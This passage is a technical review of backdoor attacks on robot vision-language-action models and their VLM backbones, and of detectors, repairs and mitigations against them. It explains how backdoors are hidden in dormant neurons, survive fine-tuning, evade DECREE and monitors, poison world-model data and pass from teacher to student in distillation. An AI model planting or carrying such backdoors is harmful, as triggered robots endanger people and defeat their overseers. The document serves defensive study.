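Chen, Long and colleagues argue in *ATAAT* that an attacker could make a robot backdoor last by storing it in dormant neurons, which are barely active during ordinary tasks. They reason that clean fine-tuning mostly updates the neurons that the new task uses, so the weights that hold the backdoor should hardly change. In OpenVLA, about 1.8% of the trainable part of the language model met their definition of dormant, with a higher share in the later layers than in the early ones.

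Before any further training, the backdoor made the robot carry out the attacker's action in 72.5% of triggered trials on LIBERO-Spatial. The experiments did not test the backdoor after clean fine-tuning, so the paper's claim that it persists is supported only by argument.

The argument agrees with the two-feature model if the neurons are inactive on the user's data. But the attacker can only measure activity on their own examples, and a neuron that is inactive in one kitchen may be active in another, or with a different camera. Low average activity is also not zero activity, as with the blue bowl. Even if the dormant neurons keep their weights, later layers may change how they use those neurons' output. The same problems apply to INFUSE, but Zhou and colleagues did fine-tune their models and test them afterwards.

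### What robot training recipes change

Teams differ a good deal in which weights they train, and the choice determines where a backdoor could escape the clean gradient altogether.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as part of the standard way to turn a VLM into a robot policy. It is probably the recipe most likely to weaken a backdoor in the backbone, but the INFUSE measurements showed that some weights change little even when training can update them.

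Hancock and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 VLM using only LoRA, because full fine-tuning tends to destroy a VLM's general knowledge. To make this work, they wrote the robot's movements as ordinary text, such as a distance in centimetres, instead of assigning them to rarely used vocabulary entries as OpenVLA does. Even before robot training, the VLM gave these descriptions a much higher probability than the rare entries, so training started with smaller errors, which generally mean smaller gradients. The finished policy kept more than 85% of the original model's performance on questions about images. LoRA is still used for older policies too, including in the *ATAAT* experiments, which adapted OpenVLA with it and left the vision encoder frozen.

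LoRA can still change the response to a trigger, because the matrix A in its correction BA usually starts with random values. When a feature never appeared in the clean data, the correction can therefore change the layer's output in an arbitrary direction. With full fine-tuning of a single layer, the weights attached to such a feature would get no update. LoRA could therefore disturb some backdoors more than full fine-tuning, even though it trains far fewer parameters. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a comparison of the two methods on the same backdoored robot checkpoint.

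Other teams freeze weights, as SmolVLA's developers did with the entire VLM in 2025. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes a more selective approach for VLAct, a backbone for robot policies built on Qwen3-VL. Its developers froze the vision encoder and the lower half of the language model while training on broad robot data, then unfroze everything for the final fine-tuning on a particular task. The broad training would leave a backdoor in the frozen parts unchanged, so the backdoor would have to survive only the final stage, which normally uses much less data. Freezing improved later performance by 3.7% on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO, which gives teams a good reason to do it apart from security.

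Knowledge insulation is a compromise between freezing the backbone and training it. The action expert uses the backbone's features, but the gradient from its action errors doesn't reach the backbone's weights. Hancock and colleagues mention this kind of blocking among the methods in use in 2025. Cai and colleagues used it in 2026, but only in the first of τ0-VLA's three training stages, while still training the backbone on images and text. A backdoor in the original Qwen3.5-2B model would therefore have to survive two later stages in which the action gradient reached the backbone's weights.

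### Keeping knowledge may keep the backdoor

These gentler recipes are all meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. Robot data cover far fewer scenes and objects than the web data used to train a VLM, so unrestricted training can overwrite features the robot will need. *Beyond Data Scaling* and Hancock and colleagues both limit how much the backbone changes to avoid this.

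A backdoor in the backbone is also something the model learned earlier, so a recipe that protects the VLM's ability to recognise a mug could protect a harmful response to one as well. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have backdoored a VLM, trained it with knowledge insulation, VLAct's partial freezing or the text-based LoRA method, and measured whether the trigger still affected the robot.

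The closest measurement comes from text models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* found that mixing in clean examples of the original task kept the backdoor at full strength.

A model may keep its general abilities through fine-tuning but lose its backdoor. The coding agents lost most of their backdoor during fine-tuning, while the two smaller models became better at solving tasks. Training on ordinary images and questions also helps preserve general abilities because it keeps using them, but it doesn't use the backdoor. A VLM that keeps 85% of its performance on image questions therefore won't necessarily keep 85% of a backdoor.

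How a training recipe preserves the model's knowledge may also matter. Freezing preserves it by keeping weights from changing. The recipes from Cai and colleagues and VLAct also mix images and text into the robot training, and a broad set of captioned pictures could easily include correctly described red balloons or blue mugs. If the backdoor makes the VLM describe such scenes wrongly, those captions would train against it. They would do much less against a backdoor that changes only the robot's movements, because captions don't specify how the arm should move.

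A team choosing a fine-tuning recipe may have to trade performance for security. Full fine-tuning on varied data has the best chance of weakening a hidden backdoor, but it also puts the VLM's useful knowledge at the greatest risk. The size of this trade-off is unknown, and a team could not measure it on its own model without knowing the trigger.

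## Testing, cleaning and monitoring a model of unknown origin

A team can't tell whether its fine-tuning on clean data has removed a backdoor, so researchers have developed ways to inspect a model's weights before use, repair weights that look suspicious, and monitor a robot while it works.

### Searching an encoder for a trigger

DECREE, which Feng, Tao and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), inspects a vision encoder. It needs some ordinary pictures, but no labels and no knowledge of what the attacker wanted. It relies on a side effect of attacks such as BadEncoder, which give every picture with the trigger nearly the same features. DECREE searches for a single pattern that makes the encoder's outputs collapse together when it is pasted onto many different pictures. The search tries to minimise

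difference between the outputs + λ × size of the pattern

where λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patterns. A big enough pattern would work on any encoder, because it would cover the pictures up. On a backdoored encoder a small one can be enough. DECREE divides the size of the pattern it finds by the largest possible size, and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. A solid square at that threshold would have sides a little under a third as long as the picture's.

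Liu and Zhang ran DECREE on the two encoders they had altered for BadVision, an attack that makes an encoder represent a triggered image as if it were a different image. The encoders scored 0.220 and 0.498, well above the 0.1 needed to pass, even though the attack almost always worked. A passing score means only that DECREE found no small pattern of the kind it searches for, so a team can't rely on it to rule out a backdoor.

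DECREE also does not examine most of a robot policy. BadVLA starts in the projector, and INFUSE, the attack on robot base models, uses the encoder, projector and language model together. Zhou and colleagues, who developed INFUSE, suggest that future defences could look for parts of a model that stay unusually static during fine-tuning. This looks difficult, because they chose the parts INFUSE uses after measuring that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes them, so the same parts would probably stay static in a clean model too.

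### Resetting part of the projector

Some repair methods go back to an earlier version of the model. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that small weight changes, chosen to do the most damage, increase errors on clean images more in backdoored projectors than in clean projectors.

Their method, Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), uses this fragility to decide what to repair. It works on channels, each of which is one output of a layer and depends on one row of the layer's weights. PSR temporarily multiplies each channel's output by

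θ × (1 + δ)

where δ is a disturbance of at most 1.6% in either direction, and θ is a score that starts at 1 and can fall to 0. Using 256 clean examples, PSR alternates between choosing δ to increase the model's error and adjusting θ to reduce it. A small penalty also pushes every θ downwards. The most fragile channels should end up with the lowest scores. PSR then resets a fixed share of them, 30% in the captioning tests on Qwen3-VL, to their values in the original pretrained model.

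Liu and colleagues tested six attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. In each attack, the attacker trained only the projector, or its equivalent in Qwen3-VL, to make the model output a fixed phrase. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of triggered pictures that produced the phrase. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR among the six attacks.

| Repair | LLaVA-1.5, captions | Qwen3-VL, captions | LLaVA-1.5, questions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
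|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4–99.4% | 91.3–99.3% | 94.2–99.9% | 90.6–96.3% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 0–99.4% | 0–99.3% | 0.8–100% | 0–96.2% |
| Resetting random channels | 0.7–34.1% | 16.4–67.8% | 0.2–53.0% | 4.0–13.1% |
| PSR | 0–1.6% | 0–1.7% | 0.1–1.4% | 0–0.6% |

Clean fine-tuning removed some backdoors but had no effect on others. It reduced the success rate of one attack on Qwen3-VL to 0%, but the model's accuracy on ordinary questions also fell from 80.4% to 0.2%. PSR usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The main exception was an attack that had already lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to 41.6%, which PSR lowered further to 26.6%.

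On Qwen3-VL's questions, resetting randomly chosen channels cut every attack's success rate from over 90% to about 13% or less. Much of PSR's benefit therefore comes from having trusted values to restore, and the rest comes from choosing the right channels.

Liu and colleagues also tried setting the selected channels to zero, which doesn't require the original model. In captioning tests with Qwen3-VL, this reduced the success rate of all four attacks to 0%, but it lowered the caption score by between 3% and 24%. Such a loss might be acceptable in a chatbot but not in a robot arm that needs to place its gripper within a centimetre or so. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a robot arm.

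PSR also worked against attackers who knew its method and had trained their backdoors to survive it. After the repair, none of those backdoors had an ASR above 2.94%. But in every experiment the backdoor was in the part of the model that PSR repairs, and a team with a suspicious robot policy wouldn't know whether that was true of theirs.

### Removing a direction from the weights

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* presents another repair, called OrthoPurify. It looks at how fine-tuning changed each weight matrix:

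ΔW = W(suspect) − W(original)

Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into directions and ranks them by how much they contribute to it. The researchers compared the five largest directions in backdoored models with those in a model fine-tuned on clean data. Most were within 30° of the clean ones, but in each of six attacks, one direction was more than 70° away. The backdoor seems to replace a direction that clean training would have used for the task.

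A defender doesn't have a clean version of the finished model for this comparison. OrthoPurify makes a rough substitute by fine-tuning the original on a few clean examples, typically for only 2 to 16 steps. This works because the main directions settle almost immediately. After two steps, the substitute already pointed to nearly the same suspicious directions as a fully trained clean model. OrthoPurify then removes every direction that is more than 50° away from the clean ones:

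W(repaired) = W(suspect) − ΔW D Dᵀ

where the columns of D are the suspicious directions. This brought the ASR close to zero for all six attacks on both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL.

The researchers also found that at least 93% of the change along the suspicious directions remained after other repairs, including clean fine-tuning, compared with at most 17% after OrthoPurify. This fits the earlier explanation of why clean training can leave a backdoor in place.

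### When the original is already poisoned

PSR and OrthoPurify both assume that someone has fine-tuned a clean public model on poisoned data, so the defender can download the public model and use it as a reference. That assumption fails if the backdoor came from the public model itself.

Suppose a publisher adds a backdoor B to clean weights W, and a team then fine-tunes the result, which changes the weights by U. The team's policy has the weights W + B + U. The only original it can download has the weights W + B, so the comparison gives

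ΔW = (W + B + U) − (W + B) = U

If the original checkpoint is already backdoored, subtracting the checkpoint's weights from those of the fine-tuned model cancels out the backdoor. OrthoPurify would then find only the team's own clean training, and resetting weights to their original values would undo that training while keeping the backdoor. Resetting or merging weights could even restore a backdoor that fine-tuning had weakened.

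A team might be able to use the model one generation further back as the reference, such as PaliGemma for a robot model built on it. But ΔW would then include the weight changes from thousands of hours of legitimate robot training, and a few steps of clean fine-tuning might not reproduce the directions of those changes. The repair could then damage the policy's skills. It also would not remove a backdoor in PaliGemma itself.

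### INFUSE after compression, noise and resets

Zhou and colleagues tested INFUSE against three simple defences after the user's clean fine-tuning. They compressed the camera images as JPEG files, added random noise to them, or reset up to 20% of the model's modules. The table shows the strongest setting of each defence on OpenVLA, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. ASR uses the task-failure formula. The last column shows the success rate with the trigger in view, estimated from that formula.

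| Defence | Success without trigger | ASR | Estimated success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 95.3% | 3% |
| JPEG, quality 20% | 90.8% | 87.5% | 7% |
| Noise | 91.5% | 91.5% | 3% |
| Resetting 20% of modules | 93.2% | 90.4% | 6% |

Compression lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 87.5%, but that drop overstates its benefit because about half of it came from the robot getting worse at ordinary tasks. With the trigger in view, the robot still failed more than 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the trigger being a whole object rather than a fine pattern.

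Fu and colleagues repeated these tests on their own reproduction of INFUSE. With compression or noise, the robot still failed every triggered trial. They also ranked modules by how far their weights were from a clean base checkpoint and reset the 20% that differed most. With the trigger in view, resetting raised success from zero to 77.2% on LIBERO-Spatial and 61.4% on LIBERO-Object, but only to 1.0% on LIBERO-Goal and 15.0% on LIBERO-Long.

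Fu and colleagues define ASR as the share of ordinary success that the trigger destroys, and it still averaged 60.1% after the reset. The different formula can't explain the gap between the two groups, because the success rates themselves differ widely: about 39% on average for Fu and colleagues and an estimated 6% for Zhou and colleagues. The two poisoned models probably differed, or the groups divided them into modules differently. Fu and colleagues also had a clean checkpoint to compare with, which a team that downloads a poisoned base model may not have. The same reset had almost no effect on BadVLA.

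They also tried Fine-Pruning, the removal of little-used neurons, which destroyed the policy. The INFUSE model completed none of 500 ordinary LIBERO-Spatial trials afterwards.

### Repair after the trigger is known

A team that has discovered the trigger can repair a policy without a trusted original. *TMT* (2026), which is mainly about a run-time detector of the same name, describes a way to do so. The backdoored policy acts as its own teacher, because it still behaves well when the trigger is absent. The researchers set up two copies of a simulated scene, one with the trigger and one without. The teacher chooses its actions from the clean scene, and the simulator carries out those actions in both. A second copy of the policy, the student, then learns to minimise

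‖student(clean scene) − teacher(clean scene)‖² + ‖student(triggered scene) − teacher(clean scene)‖²

The first term preserves the policy's normal skills, and the second teaches it to ignore the trigger.

On LIBERO-Long, the method raised the success rate with the trigger in view from 0% to 92.2% against BadVLA. It did about as well against GoBA, which makes the robot carry out the attacker's task (0.4% to 94.8%), and DropVLA, which makes it open its gripper (0% to 95.5%). Success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. These results are far better than clean fine-tuning usually achieves, but only because the training data contain the trigger. The method is therefore useful after an incident has revealed the trigger, though a second, unnoticed trigger might survive it.

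### Monitoring the policy's internal features

A run-time monitor has to detect when the backdoor becomes active, soon enough to prevent harm, but it doesn't have to find the backdoor in advance.

Fu and colleagues designed their monitor, TrustVLA, after studying what BadVLA and INFUSE do inside OpenVLA. TrustVLA takes the features of each image patch at each layer and passes them through the language model's output layer, which gives a score z for each of the V entries in the vocabulary. From these it calculates an uncertainty for the patch:

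uncertainty = V ÷ (S + V), where S = Σ (eᶻ + 1)

In an ordinary scene, the uncertainty varies from patch to patch. When a trigger is in view, the uncertainty becomes nearly uniform across the image in the late layers and unusually uneven in the first layer. TrustVLA combines several such signs into a score and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold set using clean runs.

To keep the task going, it then looks for a small area, at most 16 of the 256 patches, that brings the number back to normal when masked. If it finds one, it fills the area in to match the surroundings and gives the policy the edited image. Otherwise, it switches to a fail-safe mode.

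On the four LIBERO suites, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs with BadVLA and all 2,000 with INFUSE. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs of each model. With the trigger in view, TrustVLA raised the robot's success rate from zero to between 84.0% and 97.6%, depending on the attack and suite. A real arm running a BadVLA policy completed 15 of 30 trials of one task and 24 of 30 of the other with the defence, compared with one trial of each task without it.

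The monitor is fast enough for a slow-moving arm. OpenVLA took 103 to 114 milliseconds to compute an action, and TrustVLA added 6 to 21 milliseconds on clean runs and an average of 16 to 50 milliseconds on triggered runs. The monitor needs enough clean examples to learn what is normal. In a separate test on saved features, it misclassified 17.2% of clean samples when Fu and colleagues calibrated it on five examples, and 2.5% when they used 40.

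### Backdoors that look like normal behaviour

BadVLA and INFUSE both make the robot fail, and their effects on the model's features seem large. A backdoor that makes the robot do something smooth and purposeful might be harder to notice. *TMT* tests this with GoBA and DropVLA as well as BadVLA.

The TMT detector has two parts, both trained on runs without a trigger. One learns what the features entering the language model normally look like, given those from the previous step. The other learns how features normally change from one layer to the next. The detector raises an alarm if either part gives an unusual reading.

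The researchers trained the detectors on three LIBERO-Long tasks and tested them on other tasks. This matters because a robot in use will meet situations its owner didn't record. In the table, a false alarm is a run without a trigger in which the detector raised at least one alarm. The delay is the average number of times the policy computed new actions between the trigger's appearance and the alarm, counting only runs with an alarm.

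| Attack on OpenVLA-OFT | Detector | Triggered runs detected | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | TMT | 100% | 0.57% | 0 |
| BadVLA | TrustVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 0 |
| GoBA | TMT | 83.4% | 8.57% | 0.28 |
| GoBA | TrustVLA | 18.0% | 50.9% | 12.1 |
| DropVLA | TMT | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 |
| DropVLA | TrustVLA | 0.4% | 0.4% | – |

TrustVLA matched TMT against BadVLA but was useless against the other two attacks. On GoBA, it raised more alarms without the trigger than with it. The TMT researchers had to set up TrustVLA themselves and had an interest in beating it, but its near-perfect result on BadVLA suggests that they set it up properly. The signs TrustVLA checks for are probably specific to the kind of disruptive backdoor Fu and colleagues used to develop it.

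TMT's second part monitors only one pair of adjacent layers, which it chooses after the first part has flagged a suspicious run on a familiar task. The test on unfamiliar tasks measures detection after that choice. On GoBA, the first part alone detected only 0.57% of triggered runs on unfamiliar tasks, so TMT would probably miss a trigger that first appeared during an unfamiliar task.

With training runs from all the tasks, TMT detected 95.4% of GoBA runs and all of the DropVLA runs, with false alarms in 0.6% and 1.25% of clean runs, respectively. Recording more of the robot's normal work evidently helps a great deal. TMT also detected 87.7% of GoBA runs on another policy, π0.5, and 83.3% on VLA-Adapter, a smaller model, with false alarms in under 1% of clean runs.

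In tests on a real arm running π0.5, with 30 runs on each of two unfamiliar tasks, TMT detected every GoBA run and raised no false alarms. A much simpler detector that uses only the robot's own state had detected just 0.57% of GoBA runs in simulation but did equally well on the arm, so the arm test may have been easy.

The delay matters most for an attack like DropVLA. If the policy computed new actions every half second, an alarm after 5.68 rounds would come almost three seconds after the trigger appeared, and by then the robot could already have dropped what it was holding.

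### Painting over the trigger

Other defences edit suspicious parts of the image before the policy uses it, so they don't depend on a person responding to an alarm. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe one called Bera in *When Attention Betrays*. It looks for image patches whose features are far from those in successful clean runs and which also attract unusual attention in the model's deeper layers. Bera removes those patches, and a separate network reconstructs them.

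Li and colleagues tested Bera on real robots running OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, a policy for robot hands. They had backdoored the models by poisoning 30% of the training data, so that a trigger such as a checkerboard made the robot perform a dangerous movement. In the main tests, which used 30 trials for each of four tasks, Bera reduced the rate of dangerous movements from 90–97% to 3–13%. Ordinary task success fell by no more than one trial in 30.

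Even when Bera stopped the dangerous movement, the robot didn't always complete its task. With the trigger present, DexGraspVLA completed 74% of its trials on average after Bera edited the images. A red bottle cap was harder to remove than the checkerboard, probably because it looked as if it belonged in the scene. Li and colleagues don't report how often Bera edits harmless images or how long the editing takes, so it is hard to judge whether Bera is suitable for continuous use.

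Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, tested a similar idea on two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate and an xArm 6, using a camera-based policy smaller than a VLA. After training on five altered demonstrations, the policy dropped an item when an ordinary workshop object was in view. The attack succeeded in 8 to 10 of every 10 trials. Existing safety systems that check joint positions and forces can miss it because letting go of a screw is a normal movement for a robot.

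The defence marks the areas that matter for the task and leaves them unchanged, then checks whether the policy's attention falls on anything elsewhere and covers it. On the sorting task, the attack worked in one of five trials with the defence, and in three or four of five after clean fine-tuning with different amounts of data. With the defence, the robot completed its normal task in all five trials. Both defence results can describe the same five trials only if the robot dropped an item and still finished the job, so the paper may be combining separate runs. With so few trials, the comparison is only weak evidence that the defence works better than fine-tuning.

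The defence's effect on speed depended on the computer. On a powerful graphics card, the robot completed 32 cycles in ten minutes with the defence and 31 without it. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer suitable for a robot, it completed 29 with the defence and 32 without. Zhang and colleagues call the slowdown negligible, though a 9% loss of output could matter in a factory. They give no false-alarm rate. They also note that the defence wouldn't cover a trigger on the arm or on the object being handled, since it never edits those areas.

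### False alarms in a day's work

A false-alarm rate that looks small in a table can be unmanageable on a robot that repeats its task all day. At 29 cycles every ten minutes, a robot completes 1,392 cycles in an eight-hour shift. If each cycle carried the 8.57% false-alarm rate that TMT had on unfamiliar tasks with the GoBA policy, the operator would see

1,392 × 0.0857 ≈ 119 false alarms per shift

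or one every four minutes. Now suppose the trigger really did appear once in the shift. TMT would catch it about 83% of the time, so fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. An operator would probably have stopped taking them seriously by lunchtime.

A false-alarm rate of 0.57%, the rate for BadVLA, would mean about eight false alarms per shift, which a factory might tolerate. TrustVLA had none in 2,000 runs, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, or up to two false alarms per shift. That estimate applies only if the factory's work closely resembles the clean runs used for calibration.

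The consequences of an alarm also depend on the machine. A robot arm can usually stop until someone checks it, but a car that brakes on a motorway because of a false alarm may cause a crash. The studies that introduced these four defences did not test any of them on a driving model.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Better detectors might catch more of these attacks, but detection has limits. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that there are some backdoors no detector can find in a reasonable amount of computing time, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

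One of their results applies to any classifier that the tester can run but not look inside. The attacker adds a hidden check that treats part of the input as a digital signature for the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is true if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, a tester without the secret key can't find even one input on which the two models differ. Someone who could read the network might still notice the check.

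Their other main result covers a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to particular training methods. In one, random Fourier features, the developer fills a layer with random numbers, leaves it fixed and trains only a simple layer on top. An attacker can draw the numbers from a slightly different distribution with a hidden structure. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem that is hard if certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. An attacker who knows the hidden structure can change the model's answer to almost any input by altering the input slightly. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer, based on the assumed hardness of a statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis.

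The two theorems rule out a universal test that could certify any model as clean, whatever its design and however its supplier trained it. They don't show that backdoors in today's VLAs are undetectable, and TrustVLA and TMT do detect some of them. The proof for testers who can see the weights doesn't cover training through many layers from pretrained weights, which is how developers train VLAs. Both theorems also concern classifiers and exact digital inputs, while a robot sees a mug through a camera from changing angles.

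The same paper also shows how to make a backdoor survive further training. An attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that its outputs stay the same but the gradient of every loss function is zero. Gradient descent would then leave the backdoor unchanged. It would also leave the rest of the network unchanged, which limits the threat to robotics, because a team trying to teach the network a new task would soon notice that it wasn't learning.

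### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) proves that, in some cases, a backdoor can be removed even if nobody can detect it. The methods only require running the model, but they depend on the correct answers following a simple mathematical rule.

The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer f(x) is an exactly linear function of the input. For any random input r,

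f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

An attacker may have chosen the input x, so the user picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. In the simplest setting, where the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, each of the two inputs is completely random on its own, so the attacker can't arrange for either to contain the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the subtraction gives a wrong answer at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with 11 random values of r and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of an error to about 3 in 100 million.

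The paper extends this approach to functions that are close to linear or polynomial over the real numbers, where the method can correct the model's answers one input at a time. For functions that are close to having a few dominant Fourier components, the method can remove every backdoor from the model at once.

Nobody has shown that the right movement for a robot follows any of these rules. The right movement depends on the camera image in a very complicated way, and adding a random image to a picture of a table would produce a scene in which no movement is correct. The theorem therefore gives robotics teams no method they can use now, but it shows that a defence can sometimes work without first detecting the backdoor, if the developers know enough about what correct answers look like.

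## What teams can do when they cannot audit the model

A team that can't tell whether a downloaded model is clean may be able to lower the chance of a working backdoor by choosing its supplier more carefully, retraining more of the model or training its own. It can also assume that a backdoor might remain and limit the harm the finished policy can do.

### Choosing a supplier

Asking a supplier for the model's history takes little effort. Useful records would list every parent model and data set, give a hash for each file, and show who could change the weights before release. The main drawback is a smaller choice of models. A team that insisted on a complete history would have to reject even OpenVLA, because three of the models it builds on were released only as weights.

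Nobody appears to have measured whether well-documented models contain fewer backdoors. Records also depend on the supplier's honesty and can be wrong by accident, as the conflicting descriptions of Alpamayo 1's backbone suggest. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of embodied-agent security, call for stronger evidence than good performance on clean tasks. This evidence includes where the data came from, comparisons between model versions, and tests of whether a backdoor persists through later fine-tuning.

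A supplier can make it possible to compare a released model with earlier versions by keeping checkpoints from each stage of training. Repair methods such as OrthoPurify need a trusted earlier version, and often only the supplier has one. These checkpoints help if an intruder tampered with the final release, but not if the supplier is the attacker.

### Retraining more of the model

A team that already fine-tunes its policy can also train the parts it would normally freeze. This takes more computing power and may damage the VLM's general knowledge. The evidence that it helps against backdoors is mixed. Freezing preserved the backdoor in every direct comparison on image and text models, but the INFUSE backdoor survived fine-tuning almost intact.

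Training the projector is a sensible first step, because the projector is small and may explain why two groups got such different results for BadVLA. Judging by the experiments with coding agents, new and varied data also seem more useful than further passes over the same data. Neither step proves the model is safe.

### Training from scratch

Training without pretrained weights avoids inheriting a backdoor from them, but it can make a policy less capable. Chen and colleagues' small policy had a success rate about 19 percentage points lower on LIBERO when its vision encoder started from random weights. A larger policy would also need far more data, since even π0, which was trained on 10,000 hours of robot recordings, started from a pretrained VLM.

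The computing cost can be even harder to meet. According to Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, developers used 4,096 H100 graphics processors to train Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a world model that generates video. At an assumed $2 per processor per hour, a cluster of that size costs

4,096 × $2 × 24 ≈ $197,000 a day

A team could instead train a small policy with only one or two pretrained parts, which leaves fewer suppliers to trust. Even a team that trains every weight itself may use someone else's model to produce its training data or supervise training.

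### Training data from a world model

Recording robot demonstrations is expensive, so some developers use a world model to make more. They give it an image from a real recording and a written description of a task, and it generates a video of a robot doing the task. Another network then estimates the robot's movements in the video, and the policy is trained to imitate them.

In June 2026, Rathbun and colleagues showed how a supplier of the real recordings could exploit this process. The world model is a public one that nobody has tampered with. The supplier sells recordings of safe, competent work but alters the images too slightly for a person to notice. A policy trained directly on those recordings would behave safely. But when the buyer gives the images to the world model, the alterations can override the written description, so that the generated video shows the robot doing something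 dangerous.

The researchers tested this on a version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 that they had fine-tuned on LIBERO. They built three simulated scenes, each with three objects that a robot could misuse. It might put a bottle of oil on a stove, for example, or a fork on a plate meant for the microwave. They generated 20 videos for each object and setting, watched them, and counted those in which the robot misused the object. The table shows averages over the nine objects.

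| Camera position | Altered image, vague description | Altered image, specific description | Unaltered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar to the world model | 42% | 26% | 1% |
| Familiar | 15% | 4% | 1% |

The attack's success rate varied widely between objects, which the averages do not show. With an unfamiliar camera position and a vague description, the attack worked in 5% of videos for the oil and 100% for a gun that the robot was not supposed to put in a gift box. A buyer can write more specific descriptions, but the supplier chooses the camera position and the objects.

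The test stopped at generating videos because the researchers couldn't produce data good enough to train a VLA. Some videos showed the robot grasping objects in impossible ways or objects appearing from nowhere, and the network that estimates movements performed poorly on the new scenes. For VLAs, the attack is a proof of concept that can produce dangerous training videos, but its effect on a finished robot is unknown.

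The researchers did complete the whole process with a much simpler agent, which learned by trial and error inside another world model, DINO-WM. The agent had to reach a goal in a small simulated space with a wall. They altered 5% of the starting images so that the world model's predictions broke down unless the agent made one particular movement. In tests across five training runs, agents trained this way tended to make that movement when the trigger was in view. Without the trigger, they did their normal task as well as agents trained on clean images.

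The attacker needs the weights of the buyer's world model to compute the alterations. An attacker could realistically have them, because few buyers can afford to train their own model and most will probably use a public one.

Inspecting the purchased recordings would not reveal the attack, but inspecting the generated videos might, since anyone can recognise a fork on a plate. If 4% of the videos were dangerous, a random sample of 100 would include at least one with probability

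1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

If the supplier had altered only one recording in twenty, the share would fall to 0.2% and the probability to 18%. Automatic checks could cover more videos, but Rathbun and colleagues found that Cosmos's safety filter and a check comparing videos with their descriptions were unreliable or useless without further work.

### Supervision from a teacher model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers often use it to make a model small enough to run on a robot's own computer. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer to each question, and at each word, training moves its probabilities for the next word towards the teacher's. This seems fairly safe if the student starts without a backdoor, because its training contains no malicious answers written by the teacher.

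In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (November 2026), Fu, Zheng and colleagues showed that a backdoor can still pass from a teacher model to its student. They backdoored teachers from three families of VLMs to refuse to answer when an image contained a faint textured patch. The students were official clean checkpoints. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of images with the patch that the student refuses to describe or answer questions about.

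In all six pairs of teacher and student, the attack success rate rose sharply once the share of training images containing the patch passed a threshold. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL student and a teacher of the same size, the rate was 0% when 5% of the images contained the patch and 99.7% when 10% did. The student captioned ordinary images about equally well in both cases. A team that tested a student early in training, or after a small trial run, could therefore find no backdoor even though one was about to appear.

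The arithmetic of training explains the sudden change. Let p be the student's probability of refusing, and let z = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). In simplified form, each step changes z by an amount

change in z ∝ p × (1 − p) × (h − z)

where h measures how strongly the teacher favours refusal. If h is 4, a student with a 0.1% chance of refusing gets a change proportional to 0.011. At a 10% chance of refusing, the figure is 0.56, about 50 times as large. The backdoor grows very slowly until refusal becomes reasonably likely, and then it grows fast. In one pair, the ASR rose from zero to about 90% in 50 training steps.

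Fu and colleagues removed malicious answers from the training by discarding every answer in which the student refused, but the ASR still reached 78.07% to 99.67%, depending on the pair. The teacher's probabilities had made refusal more likely even while the student was writing normal answers.

In the hardest test for the attacker, the student trained only on clean public images. With a different trigger, a faint texture over the whole image, a 3-billion-parameter student had an attack success rate of 73.03%. It also refused 5.00% of ordinary images, which a developer might well notice, although this rate varied greatly between runs. The researchers suggest that textures in natural photographs weakly activated the teacher's backdoor, but they say the mechanism is still unclear.

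Each student came from the same model family as its teacher, so the backdoor might not pass between less similar models. Refusing is also a much simpler behavior than moving a robot arm. A robot that relies on a VLM for planning might stop if the VLM refused, but nobody appears to have tested whether a teacher can pass on a backdoor that controls an arm's movements.

Because of these two attacks, a supplier's records need to cover any world model that generated demonstrations and any teacher that supervised training, as well as the parent weights. A list of parent weights alone would omit Qwen2.5-VL from SmolVLA's history, although Qwen2.5-VL rewrote many of the instructions that SmolVLA learned from.

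### Independent speed, force and collision limits

A team can put a separate safety controller between the policy and the motors. The controller slows or stops the machine when it moves too fast, pushes too hard or gets too close to something. This works even if the team doesn't know the trigger or whether a backdoor exists. The controller needs its own sensors so that it doesn't rely on the backbone.

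For a robot arm working near people, a simplified rule for the smallest safe gap is

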